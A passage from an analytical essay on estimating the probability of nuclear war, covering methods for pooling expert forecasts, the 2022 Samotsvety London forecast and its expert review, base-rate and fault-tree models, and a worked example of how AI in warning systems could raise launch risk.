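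The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence well. Christian Genest and James Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, reviewed the properties that statisticians had proposed for a good rule. One is that the result should be the same whether the estimates are updated before or after they are combined. Suppose all five panellists agree that a new intelligence report multiplies the odds of a false alarm by ten. With the geometric mean of odds, the combined probability becomes 2.2% in either order. The arithmetic mean is 2.2% before the report. Updating that figure gives 18.6%, while updating the five answers first and then averaging them gives 12.7%.

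No simple rule has every attractive property, however. When each expert's probabilities for a set of outcomes add up to 100%, their arithmetic means do too, but their geometric means may not. The geometric mean is also zero if anyone answers zero, however high the other answers are. In the 2024 survey, two of the 110 experts gave a catastrophe no chance at all, which would have made the experts' geometric mean zero even if the other 108 had all said 99%. Those two answers had almost no effect on the median.

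An analyst can replace zeros with a very small number, but must choose which one. In the survey of 110 people, using 0.0000001% instead of 0.01% for both zeros would lower the result by only about a fifth. A small panel is much more sensitive to very low answers. If the lowest of the five panellists had said 0.000001% rather than 0.01%, the geometric mean would have fallen about sixfold, from 0.22% to about 0.035%, even though probably no one knows enough about nuclear command to tell those two probabilities apart.

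### Extremizing

Suppose five people each give an event a 70% chance, each based on different evidence. If they pooled that evidence, they should be more confident than 70%. Raising their combined odds to the power 1.5 gives 78%. Baron and colleagues call this the second reason for making combined forecasts more extreme. Unlike random errors, it affects the median too.

Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, tested this kind of adjustment on 69 geopolitical questions answered by more than 1,300 people. Their method averages the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, and then multiplies that average by a constant fitted to past results. It outperformed several widely used rules, including simple averages.

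Forecasts about nuclear command don't fit this model well, because forecasters mostly have the same evidence. They have read about the 1979 and 1983 alarms, they know that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and few of them know anything secret. If five people say 0.1% because they have all read the same history, extremizing would count that one piece of evidence several times.

The usual formula can move a rare-event forecast in the wrong direction. It pushes any probability below 50% downwards, but 50% is a strange starting point for an event that almost never happens. Suppose the panellists all began with a base rate of 0.05% a year, and their separate evidence led them to a combined estimate of 0.22%. If their evidence is independent, pooling it should raise the estimate above 0.22%, but the formula cuts it to 0.01%.

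An alternative is to extremize away from the base rate:

extremized odds = base-rate odds × (combined odds ÷ base-rate odds)^a

With a = 1.5, this gives 0.47%, about 45 times the standard result. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, 2022) gives a theoretical argument for moving the combined forecast away from the starting probability, here the base rate, rather than from 50%. This version is more sensible for nuclear risk, but it requires forecasters to agree on a base rate, which they often can't.

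Forecasting tournaments offer little help in choosing among the rules at such low probabilities. As Williams and colleagues note, most of the evidence that skilled forecasters beat chance comes from questions that resolve within one to six months. The usual scores also differ very little between small probabilities. If the false alarm doesn't happen, a forecast of 2.2% gets a Brier score of about 0.0005 and one of 0.01% gets almost zero. Moving a correct forecast from 70% to 80% improves the score by 0.05, about a hundred times that difference. A rule can therefore win a tournament by forecasting elections and summits well and still be badly wrong about rare disasters.

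### Giving some people more weight

All the rules so far treat the forecasters equally. A weighted mean multiplies each answer by a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

weighted mean = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

An analyst can weight the logarithms of the odds in the same way. Choosing the weights is the hard part. The Metaculus Prediction, as Wehsener and colleagues described it in 2022, gave more weight to people with accurate and well-calibrated records on the site and used machine learning to optimize the combination. Weighting by past record works best when forecasters have answered hundreds of questions whose outcomes are now known. Most nuclear experts have no such record, and people who forecast elections well may not do as well on questions about warning systems.

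Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) offers a way to weight experts who have no track record. In his classical model, the experts first answer test questions on the same subject, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her lowest values, 45% between her lowest and middle values, 45% between her middle and highest values, and 5% above her highest values.

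Cooke's calibration score measures how plausible her actual pattern of results would be if she were well calibrated. Her information score is higher if her ranges are narrow, so she can't do well just by giving enormous ranges. Her weight is proportional to the two scores multiplied together, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets zero:

weight ∝ calibration × information

Suppose the test gives a weight of 0.6 to the panellist who said 0.1%, 0.4 to the one who said 1%, and zero to everyone else. The combined estimate is 0.46%. If the weight of 0.6 had gone to the panellist who said 10% instead of the one who said 0.1%, the combined estimate would have been 6.4%.

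Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies in 2017. They calculated weights from some of each study's test questions and checked them on the rest. The weighted combinations did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies. This is good evidence for the method in fields that have suitable test questions, but nuclear command has few. An analyst could ask how many Missile Display Conferences NORAD held in 1980, but a historian might remember the number rather than estimate it, and a Chinese or Russian version of the question would have no public answer. An expert who knows how often American sensors misfired in 1980 also does not necessarily know how a neural network will fail in 2035.

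In the 2024 survey, whether weighting experts by their scores would lower or raise their combined estimate depends on the choice of test. Williams and colleagues couldn't wait until 2045 to score participants, so they asked them to predict the median expert's answers. The third of experts who best predicted the median for a nuclear catastrophe gave it a median probability of 2%, while the worst third gave it 25%. Weighting by this score would therefore lower the experts' estimate. But the experts who best predicted their colleagues' answers about events before 2030 generally gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so weighting by that score would raise it. The first pattern is also partly circular, because an expert who gives 50% and expects colleagues to agree will predict the median badly.

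### Discussion before combination

Experts can also share their reasons before anyone combines the numbers. The best-known procedure is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the early years of the Cold War. Participants answer separately, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and participants can then revise their estimates. The coordinator may repeat these steps several times. Anonymity keeps participants from deferring to the most senior person in the group.

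*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, 1963) describes one of the first uses of the method, which was also about nuclear war. Seven experts took the point of view of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers differed by a factor of 100, and after several rounds they were within about a factor of two.

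If discussion brought the invented panel to 0.05%, 0.08%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, the arithmetic mean would fall from 2.2% to 0.5%. The median would stay at 0.1%, and the geometric mean of odds would drop only slightly, to 0.19%, so the choice of rule would matter much less. Closer agreement wouldn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, because the panellist who came down from 10% to 2% might have learned something or might just have felt foolish. Discussion also gives the forecasters more evidence in common, which weakens the case for extremizing.

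The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 workshops on nuclear escalation used a procedure meant to let participants share reasons without encouraging them to copy each other's numbers. Each of the three workshops had 12 to 14 participants, including skilled forecasters, nuclear specialists and country experts. They estimated the chance that invented crises, set in 2029 and each beginning with 25 deaths, would escalate from one threshold to the next. For the first crisis, participants wrote down their probabilities for each stage and then discussed how events might unfold, but the organizers told them not to reveal their numbers. They could revise their estimates until they submitted them. The group saw the results and discussed why they disagreed only after that.

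In a Delphi exercise, a participant who has misread the question may realize it when she sees that her answer is a thousand times everyone else's. Carnegie's participants would have discovered such a mistake only after submitting. But Carnegie's final estimates are better evidence of what people really thought, because nobody could see the average and drift towards it. Metaculus was less strict with its 2022 group, whose members exchanged written comments and discussed their predictions in two video calls.

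### The risk of a nuclear strike on London

The choice of rule had practical consequences in March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, when some people in London were wondering whether to leave. Samotsvety (2022) is a forecasting group that had won the first two seasons of the CSET-Foretell competition. Between 6 and 10 March, it asked eight forecasters, five of them its own members, how likely a person in London was to die in a nuclear explosion there in the next month.

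The group measured the risk in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. It broke the question into four parts: the chance of nuclear warfare between NATO and Russia, the chance that it would reach central London, the chance that someone watching the news would fail to leave in time, and the share of people an explosion would kill. Its combined answers were 0.067%, 18%, 25% and 78%:

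0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 ≈ 0.000024

That is about 24 micromorts, equivalent to losing about ten hours of life for someone with 50 years left to live. Leaving London would also mean losing time and work, so Samotsvety didn't recommend it.

The individual forecasts behind the combined figure of 24 micromorts ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5, according to Samotsvety. That is a factor of about a million, or six orders of magnitude. The Carnegie Endowment later described the spread as seven orders of magnitude, but the endpoints it gives differ by a factor of four million, or about six and a half orders. The forecasters all had excellent records and were answering the same question in the same week. The lowest forecast amounts to an average loss of less than a second of life for each person who spends a month in London, and the highest to about two days.

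The group combined these answers into 24 micromorts by removing the highest and lowest forecasts and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. With all eight forecasts included, the result was 3.1 micromorts, mainly because of the very low forecast. If eight forecasters all say 24 and one changes her answer to 0.0001, the geometric mean falls to about 5, whereas changing it to 112.5 raises the mean only to about 29. In the comments on *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Forecasts March 2022* (2022), a reader asked why the chance of a nuclear war in the next month, 0.034% with all forecasters included, was so low for such a tense month. A reply explained that one forecaster had given a very low number. This was one reason the group preferred to exclude the extremes, which gave a chance of 0.067%.

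Removing the extremes was probably the right decision. Nobody can justify a probability of one in ten billion for a month in which Russia had just raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. But the group defended the choice by pointing to how extreme the outliers were, which suggests it chose the rule after seeing the answers. Setting the rule beforehand would have been better. The arithmetic mean does not require removing the low extreme. If the six remaining answers ran from 7 to 61 micromorts, as the published range suggests, the mean of all eight must be between 26 and 53.

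The discussion also produced a good argument for the arithmetic mean. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said that the group's estimate might be too low, with a chance of about 25% that it was off by a factor of ten or more and 5% that it was off by a factor of a hundred. Another commenter pointed out what this implied for an estimate of X:

0.75 × X + 0.20 × 10X + 0.05 × 100X = 7.75X

If Lifland believed those figures, his own probability should have been nearly eight times the group's. He accepted the logic but decided he had doubted the group's estimate too much, so he cut the two chances to about 10% and 0.5%. Those figures would still roughly double the estimate, because it is so low that even a small chance of its being badly wrong matters a great deal.

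### The nuclear expert's review

J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy researcher at New America who had worked on the Senate's approval of the New START arms control treaty, reviewed the forecast. Josh Rosenberg, who worked with Tetlock's research team, edited the review and arranged it as a friendly test of whether specialists and generalist forecasters could learn from each other. Scoblic was reluctant to give numbers but did so to find out where the two sides disagreed.

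| | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London hit, if there is an exchange | 18% | 65% |
| Failure to leave in time, if London is hit | 25% | 70% |
| Share of people killed | 78% | 78% |
| Death in the next month | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts |

Scoblic's estimate was about 15 times as high, at roughly a week of lost life rather than ten hours. His higher probability of nuclear war accounts for only a factor of 1.5 of that difference. He calculated this probability by adding a step for a conventional war between NATO and Russia. He gave such a war a 5% chance of starting over the next year and, if it started, a 25% chance of turning nuclear. He also doubted the group's reasons for thinking the world was safer than in the Cold War. The group's mention of "new de-escalation methods" linked to a page about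 the Washington-Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963, and most US-Russian arms control treaties had since collapsed.

The biggest disagreement, a factor of 3.6, was over whether a nuclear war could be kept away from London. Scoblic argued that the group's 18% amounted to 82% confidence that leaders could control escalation after nuclear weapons had already gone off, which strategists have argued about since the start of the Cold War. London also contains the political and military leaders whom Russian doctrine treats as targets. Two members of Samotsvety, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, replied that a probability doesn't have to be near 50% just because the question is hard. With four possible outcomes, such as a single accident, a war contained in Ukraine, one contained in Europe, and one that reaches London, a forecaster who knew nothing would give each 25%. Scoblic answered that "contained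 in Ukraine" could just as easily be divided into several smaller outcomes, which would make London look safer without any new evidence. He was right, though this doesn't support his 65% either.

Part of the disagreement was about what the questions meant. Scoblic first assumed the group meant a single tactical weapon, which he estimated would kill about 8% of people in central London, compared with the group's 78%. Once the group explained that it had included larger attacks, he accepted its figure. On evacuation, he had pictured people trying to leave after a nuclear war had begun in Europe, while the group had in mind readers with a plan to leave much earlier. Using the group's 25% lowers his answer to about 130 micromorts. Yagudin and Sempere said this adjustment put him within the range of their forecasters, though 130 is slightly above the group's highest published answer of 112.5.

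Their other correction was to the rule for combining estimates. Both sides had cited an analysis by Luisa Rodríguez, of Rethink Priorities, which put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. Rodríguez had taken the arithmetic mean of several estimates. According to Yagudin and Sempere, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.13%, and Scoblic should have started from there instead of adjusting 0.38% upwards to 0.65%. Scoblic agreed that this would lower his estimate a bit. But his 0.65% estimated the risk before the invasion and wasn't used in the multiplication that produced 370 micromorts, so the correction narrows the gap less than the two forecasters suggested.

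They were also too quick to describe the geometric mean as best practice. Samotsvety had taken the rule from a blog post, *When Pooling Forecasts, Use the Geometric Mean of Odds*. The group noted that the post's author had since proposed a more complicated method, which the group didn't yet fully understand. Some members preferred to combine deviations from a base rate, although that method had been tested less.

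The group concluded that the review was on the whole a good sign, since experts are usually more pessimistic than forecasters. This reasoning dismisses disagreement a little too easily, because an expert could differ by a factor of ten without giving the group much reason to change its mind. The group's combination rule would also have limited the effect of Scoblic's estimate. If he had joined as a ninth forecaster, his 370 micromorts would have been the highest answer, and the rule would have removed it. The rule would then have included the old maximum of 112.5, raising the combined estimate only from 24 to about 30.

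Scoblic also objected to describing nuclear war in micromorts and lost hours. He thought these units made it sound trivial, and that policymakers would ignore the forecast or take a small number as permission to worry about something else. The objection is fair for an audience of officials, but the original readers were deciding whether to leave a city, and hours of life were a sensible measure for that decision.

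In October, Samotsvety (2022) updated its forecasts. It put the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London at about 0.02% over the next one to three months, compared with about 0.01% for a single month in March. It put the chance that Russia would use one in Ukraine within a year at 16%. The group also gave readers a template for entering their own estimates. It guessed that readers who stayed in London would lose between 2 and 300 hours, a range that conveys the uncertainty much better than March's single figure of ten hours.

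## Building an estimate from base rates and fault trees

Combining forecasters' opinions cannot supply evidence the forecasters lacked, so some analysts calculate estimates starting from the historical record. That record contains no known accidental or inadvertent nuclear detonation from 1945 to 2026. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett noted in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018) that no weapon had gone off by accident.

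### What 81 empty years allow

A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Dividing zero events by 81 years gives a rate of zero, which hardly anyone believes. The oldest way round this is Laplace's rule. If an event happened in k of the past n years, its probability next year is:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With k = 0 and n = 81, the rule gives 1 ÷ 83, or about 1.2%. It assumes, before looking at any data, that every yearly probability from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This is an odd assumption, because it implies a 50% chance of a mistaken detonation in the first year. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on probabilities near 0% and 100%. It changes the formula to (k + ½) ÷ (n + 1), which halves the estimate to about 0.6% using the same data.

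An analyst can also calculate how high the yearly risk could be before a record with no events becomes very unlikely. If the yearly probability is u, the chance of 81 years in a row without an event is (1 − u)^81. Setting that chance to 5% gives a u of about 3.6%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, gives 3.7%.

All these figures depend on when the count begins. In 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons, so nobody could have launched them on a false warning of nuclear attack. Barrett and colleagues start in 1975, by which time they think today's warning systems and launch procedures were roughly in place. The 51 years since then give 1.9% by Laplace's rule and an upper bound of 5.7%.

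The record is much less useful for ruling out low estimates. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance of 81 years without an event would be less than 2%. At 1% a year it would be 44%, at 0.1% it would be 92%, and at 0.01% it would be 99%. The record is therefore strong evidence against 5% but barely helps distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, and much of the disagreement is in that lower range. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert's estimate for inadvertent detonation was 13 times the median superforecaster's, but a record with no events is only 1.2 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

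### Only survivors can count

Baum and colleagues, drawing on work by Milan Ćirković and others, argue that the years without nuclear war look more reassuring than they should. Anyone counting those years lives in a world that survived them, since a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

In 1,000 copies of the world, each with a 3% risk of nuclear war every year, about 85 would have had no war after 81 years. If a war always killed everyone, every living person would see a record with no nuclear war however dangerous the world was, so they couldn't learn much from it. But if a war killed a tenth of the population, about 91% of the people alive after 81 years would live in worlds that had had one. A record with no war would then be good evidence that the risk was below 3%.

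Even in the extreme case, someone who treats her own existence as evidence should still lean towards a lower risk, because 922 of the 1,000 worlds would still have people in them if the risk were 0.1% a year, compared with 85 if it were 3%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is legitimate.

The objection matters little for most of the events considered here. An accidental detonation at a missile base would leave almost everyone alive to record it, and so would a war that killed 10 million people, about 0.1% of humanity. The objection matters more for an all-out war between the United States and Russia. Baum and colleagues add that even a smaller war would have led people to very different theories about deterrence, so some of today's confidence in current theories comes from the same run of luck or good management that analysts are trying to explain.

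### How many close calls?

Because there are no detonations to count, the obvious substitute is to count close calls, which are incidents that could plausibly have led to nuclear use but did not. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman, a retired Stanford engineering professor, compares each year to a coin toss. Every toss since 1955 has come up tails, meaning no nuclear use, but a coin that wobbled on its edge before falling, as in a year with a close call, suggests a higher risk than one that fell flat at once.

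Historians disagree about how often the world has come close to nuclear war. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* describes a series of disturbing incidents, including several in which individuals prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and rated them from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, says there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

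Most of the difference comes from what each author counts.

| What counts | Source | Number | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| American alerts from one sensor system, 1977–1983 | Barrett and colleagues | 999 | 2.6 days |
| American alerts corroborated by a second sensor system, 1977–1983 | Barrett and colleagues | 6 | 14 months |
| Incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, 1945–2018 | Baum and colleagues | 59 | 15 months |
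| False alarms that led an American or Russian leader to consider launching, 1975–2012 | Barrett and colleagues | 1 | 37 years |
| Major crises, 1955–2021 | Hellman | 1 | 66 years |
| Incidents that came close to nuclear war, 1945–2017 | Tertrais | 0 | – |

Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, one of which is the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far. Their list is deliberately broad and includes the British ships that carried nuclear depth charges towards the Falkland Islands in 1982, before the government decided to send the weapons home. The only false alarm known to have reached a leader in this way came in 1995, when Russian warning systems picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine.

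A high count doesn't necessarily mean a high risk, because the count is only one of two factors:

yearly risk = close calls per year × probability that a close call ends in nuclear use

A broad definition of an incident raises the number counted each year and should lower the chance that each one leads to war. Taking the count from a broad list and the probability from a frightening example therefore overstates the risk. If 0.8 incidents a year each had the one-in-three chance of war that President Kennedy saw in the Cuban missile crisis, the risk would be about 27% a year, which 81 years without nuclear war rule out.

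Counting incidents without judging how close each came to war also adds no information. Suppose an analyst knows only that none of the 59 incidents led to war. Laplace's rule gives each incident a 1 in 61 chance of leading to war, or 1.6%. At 0.8 incidents a year, that is 1.3% a year. Applying the rule directly to the 73 years from 1945 to 2018, without counting incidents, also gives 1 ÷ 75 = 1.3%. A longer list raises the number of incidents per year but lowers the estimated chance that each one leads to war, and the two effects cancel.

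The useful information has to come from judging how far each incident went, and even people who were present disagreed about that. Hellman collects their views of the Cuban missile crisis. Douglas Dillon, one of Kennedy's advisers, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange, and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. With one such crisis in 66 years, the annual risk from this source would be 0.015% using Bundy's figure and 0.5% to 0.8% using Kennedy's.

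Later evidence can change such judgments without settling them. According to a crew member's account that emerged in 2002, the captain of a Soviet submarine under attack from American destroyers ordered a nuclear torpedo readied before another officer talked him down. Hellman thinks a 25% chance of firing would be a reasonable estimate if the reports are correct. Baum and colleagues point out that by other accounts the submarine never came close to firing. Secrecy also limits the evidence. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, argues that public lists of incidents are biased and incomplete, and that a better list would help set a lower bound on the risk. It would do so only if the incidents on it were actually dangerous.

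### A fault tree for false alarms

A fault tree breaks a failure into component events whose probabilities an analyst can estimate separately. Hellman illustrates why this is useful with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had never crashed before July 2000. Its tyres had burst between ten and 100 times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of the bursts had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal crash, a tyre burst and punctured a fuel tank, and a fire followed. Someone who had studied the earlier bursts and punctures could have seen the danger before any Concorde crashed.

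Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The event at the top is a launch by either country in response to mistaken signs of attack. Below it, AND gates join events that must all happen, multiplying the rate of the first by the probabilities of the others. OR gates add the rates of alternative routes when any one of them would be enough.

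In a calm period, a mistaken launch requires three failures: a corroborated false alarm reaches a Threat Assessment Conference, officers escalate it to a Missile Attack Conference or the Russian equivalent, and the leader decides to launch.

In a crisis, an alert from just one sensor system may also be enough to cause a mistaken launch, if operators can't explain it before the leader has to decide. A terrorist nuclear explosion could look like the start of an attack, in a crisis or in calm times, but this adds little to the estimate.

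If route i begins with an event that occurs xᵢ times a year, and the later steps have probabilities pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on, the total rate is:

x = x₁ × p₁₁ × p₁₂ × … + x₂ × p₂₁ × p₂₂ × … + …

The probability of at least one launch in t years is then 1 − e^(−xt), assuming the events occur at random and at a constant average rate.

The time available matters a great deal in the crisis branch. Barrett and colleagues assume that operators take an average of y minutes to resolve an alert, with y most likely 3.5, and that the chance an alert is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). If a leader has 16 minutes, about 1% of alerts are still unresolved when the time is up. If the apparent attack comes from a submarine near the coast, the leader may have almost no time, and nearly all alerts would still be unresolved. In the model, the median risk would therefore fall by two-thirds if both countries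 credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's shores.

#### The data and the assumptions about crises

The alarm rates come from American figures for 1977 to 1983, when there were 43 to 255 single-sensor alerts a year and either zero or two corroborated ones. NORAD stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that the rates stayed much the same for three decades and that the Russian system behaves like the American one.

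In the model, the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis is between 0% and 6%, most likely 2%, and a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. The 2% comes from counting one crisis, over Cuba, in 50 years. With a 2% yearly chance of a three-week crisis, the two countries would be in crisis about 0.1% of the time. Yet crises account for roughly half of the risk in the main version of the model, so an average day of crisis must be several hundred times as dangerous as a calm one.

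Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Barrett and colleagues gave each a range and had a computer draw 10,000 combinations from the ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. They also ran a version in which leaders never believe a false alarm in calm times.

| Yearly probability of inadvertent US-Russian nuclear war | Launch possible in calm or crisis | Launch possible only in crisis |
|---|---|---|
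| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Range containing 90% of results | 0.02%–7% | 0.001%–5% |

The top of the model's main range is 350 times the bottom. The median, 0.9% a year, is about four times the yearly rate implied by the median expert forecast in 2024 and about 50 times the superforecasters' rate, even though the model covers only two nuclear-armed states and the surveys covered all of them.

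#### Where the result comes from

A rough calculation with averages shows why the model's figures are so high. Six corroborated alarms in seven years is 0.86 a year, or 1.7 for the two countries together. Over the 37 years to 2012, that makes about 63 alarms. For steps that had never happened, Barrett and colleagues used a distribution whose average is the same as Laplace's rule. If none of the 63 alarms was promoted, the average chance of promotion is 1 ÷ 65, or 1.5%. For the launch decision in calm times, they had one case, the Norwegian rocket, in which Russia did not launch, so the average chance of launch is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%.

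1.7 × 0.015 × 0.33 ≈ 0.008, or a little under 1% a year

This is close to the one-percentage-point difference between the two means in the table. But two of its three factors come from applying Laplace's rule to very small samples. The formula gives 33% when a leader has faced the decision once and declined, so the figure isn't evidence that a leader would launch one time in three. For launches in a crisis there were no cases, so the model weights every value from 0% to 100% equally, which averages 50%. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method's shortcomings are probably most obvious in the launch decision.

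The model also seems to treat the Norwegian rocket inconsistently. It counts the incident as having reached the highest level when estimating the launch decision, but uses a formula for events that have never happened when estimating promotion to that level. Counting one promotion in 63 would double the estimated chance of promotion, to about 3%. A more sceptical analyst could just as reasonably put the chance of a launch in calm times far below 33%, because Russian leaders had several reasons in 1995 to doubt that an attack was coming.

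The absence of an inadvertent nuclear war so far is only a weak check on these estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one would be strong evidence against a mean annual probability above 8%, but their own mean was 2%. They expected many readers to find even 8% too high to be a useful test. At 2% a year, the chance of no inadvertent war in the 51 years from 1975 to 2026 would be about 36%, so the later years haven't refuted the model either.

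### Hellman's chain and the 14 scenarios

Hellman's 2008 model covers a different route, in which a crisis like the one over Cuba escalates. Its formula is a single chain:

yearly rate = initiating events per year × P(major crisis) × P(nuclear weapon used) × P(full-scale war)

*Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) describes the three events used to calculate the first two numbers: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Three events in about 50 years gives a rate of 6% a year, and one of the three led to a major crisis, which gives a probability of 33%. There are no comparable events for the last two steps, so Hellman used 10% to 50% for each.

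- Low: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02% a year
- High: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5% a year

Hellman published this estimate as a range, and it covers only one route. Baum and colleagues observe that the range is also too narrow because it treats the first two numbers as known. With slightly different luck, there might have been no initiating events, or five.

Hellman's later estimate, which covers all routes to nuclear war, is about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He reaches it by ruling out 10% as too high and 0.1% as too low. At 10% a year, the world would have had less than one chance in 1,000 of avoiding nuclear war for the 66 years from 1955. At 0.1%, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. There would be some 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis in that time, and Hellman thinks at least one of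 them would probably end in nuclear war.

The upper limit is sound, but the lower one depends on how dangerous each crisis is. Fifteen crises would have a 79% chance of producing a war if each carried a 10% risk, but only a 14% chance if Bundy's one in 100 is right, in which case 0.1% a year would no longer be too low. Ruling out annual risks of 10% and 0.1% would also not make 1% the best estimate, since the truth could be anywhere between them.

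Hellman's and Barrett's figures are both near 1%, but Hellman's supports Barrett's less than it seems to. Barrett and colleagues make the comparison themselves but note that Hellman's estimate covers all causes, while theirs covers only false alarms. If both were exactly right, false alarms would account for almost all of the danger. The models also share an input, since Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rates from Hellman.

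Both models use a constant rate, although Hellman thinks the risk varies enormously. He estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis contained more than 10% of all the risk since 1955. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette about once every 15 years, and was now playing once a year while the war in Ukraine continued. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the annual risk rises from 1.1% to 17%.

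Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war in a model with 14 scenarios. In six of them, a state strikes first on purpose, after a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis that escalates intentionally or inadvertently. In four, a state mistakes a terrorist, unauthorized or accidental explosion for an attack. The last four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a nonmilitary event such as a rocket launch, human error or a technical glitch.

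They don't give a total. They write that estimating the probabilities would require "considerable guesswork" and that the result would probably be quite mistaken. Leaving out the total is reasonable, though disappointing for a policymaker who wants a number. Assigning a probability to each step of 14 scenarios would take dozens of guesses, and the final figure would look more reliable than any of them.

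### Adding AI to the tree

None of these models includes AI as a separate component. Baum and colleagues expected technical glitches to become a smaller danger over time, as long as governments bought their technology wisely. A hypothetical example shows how AI might change that expectation.

Suppose a country's warning system produces 0.3 serious false alarms a year. One in ten occurs during a crisis, and only those are dangerous. In 2% of the dangerous cases, nobody catches the error before a launch.

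0.3 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0006, or 0.06% a year

The 10% figure is high. It depends on "crisis" covering many more confrontations than it does under Barrett's definition, or on alarms clustering in tense periods. If alarms arrived at random and crises took up only 0.1% of the time, the result would be 100 times smaller.

Now suppose the country installs AI that halves the number of alarms. Operators come to trust the system, and the alarms that remain are more convincing, so the share that nobody catches triples to 6%.

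0.15 × 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.0009, or 0.09% a year

The system produces half as many false alarms and is 50% more likely to cause a war.

#### The break-even condition

Let L be the number of serious alarms a year, c the share that occur in a crisis, and s the share of those crisis alarms that nobody catches. AI multiplies L by a and s by m.

- Risk without AI: L × c × s
- Risk with AI: (a × L) × c × (m × s)
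- Risk with AI ÷ risk without AI: a × m

AI therefore reduces the risk only if a × m is less than 1. If it halves the alarms, the share of alarms not caught can double, from 2% to 4%, before the benefit disappears. If it removes 90% of them, the share can rise tenfold, to 20%. This test doesn't require the alarm rate, which nobody outside the military knows, or the frequency of crises, which nobody knows. If AI also changed how often alarms coincide with crises, the product would need a third factor for that change.

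The share of alarms that people miss can rise even if operators stay just as careful. Suppose that 0.2 of the original 0.3 alarms are easy ones, which people always catch, and that people miss 6% of the other 0.1. The overall share missed is 2%, as before. If the AI removes 0.15 alarms, all of them easy, the total halves and the share missed doubles to 4%. The risk doesn't change, because people would have caught every alarm the AI removed.

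AI may also add alarms of its own. If it removes half of the old ones at random but introduces 0.05 new ones a year, the total still falls by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2. But if people miss 10% of the unfamiliar new alarms, the risk is:

0.10 × (0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.10) = 0.0008, or 0.08% a year

Here the two effects balance if people miss 6% of the new alarms.

A government would find it hard to tell which case it was in. Counting alarms would help only slowly, because a rate of 0.3 a year would produce an average of three in a decade, and a rate of 0.15 would still have a 19% chance of producing three or more. The government couldn't measure the share of alarms that waiting fails to catch, because the first clear sign would be a launch. The only practical way to estimate that share beforehand is to test how people respond to false alarms in exercises and experiments.

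### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if each is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the 2% in the example comes from two checks. An officer at the warning centre misses one false alarm in ten, and a second officer, who consults a separate source, misses one in five of those that get past the first. Together they miss 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of false alarms. If AI merges the sources and both officers look at the same picture, an error that misleads the first will often mislead the second. If the second officer now misses 60% of the false alarms that get past the first, together they miss 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%.

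This is the tripling assumed above, and it can happen without either officer getting worse at the job. The second could still miss 20% of all false alarms but would miss them on the same occasions as the first, so testing each officer separately would not reveal the problem.

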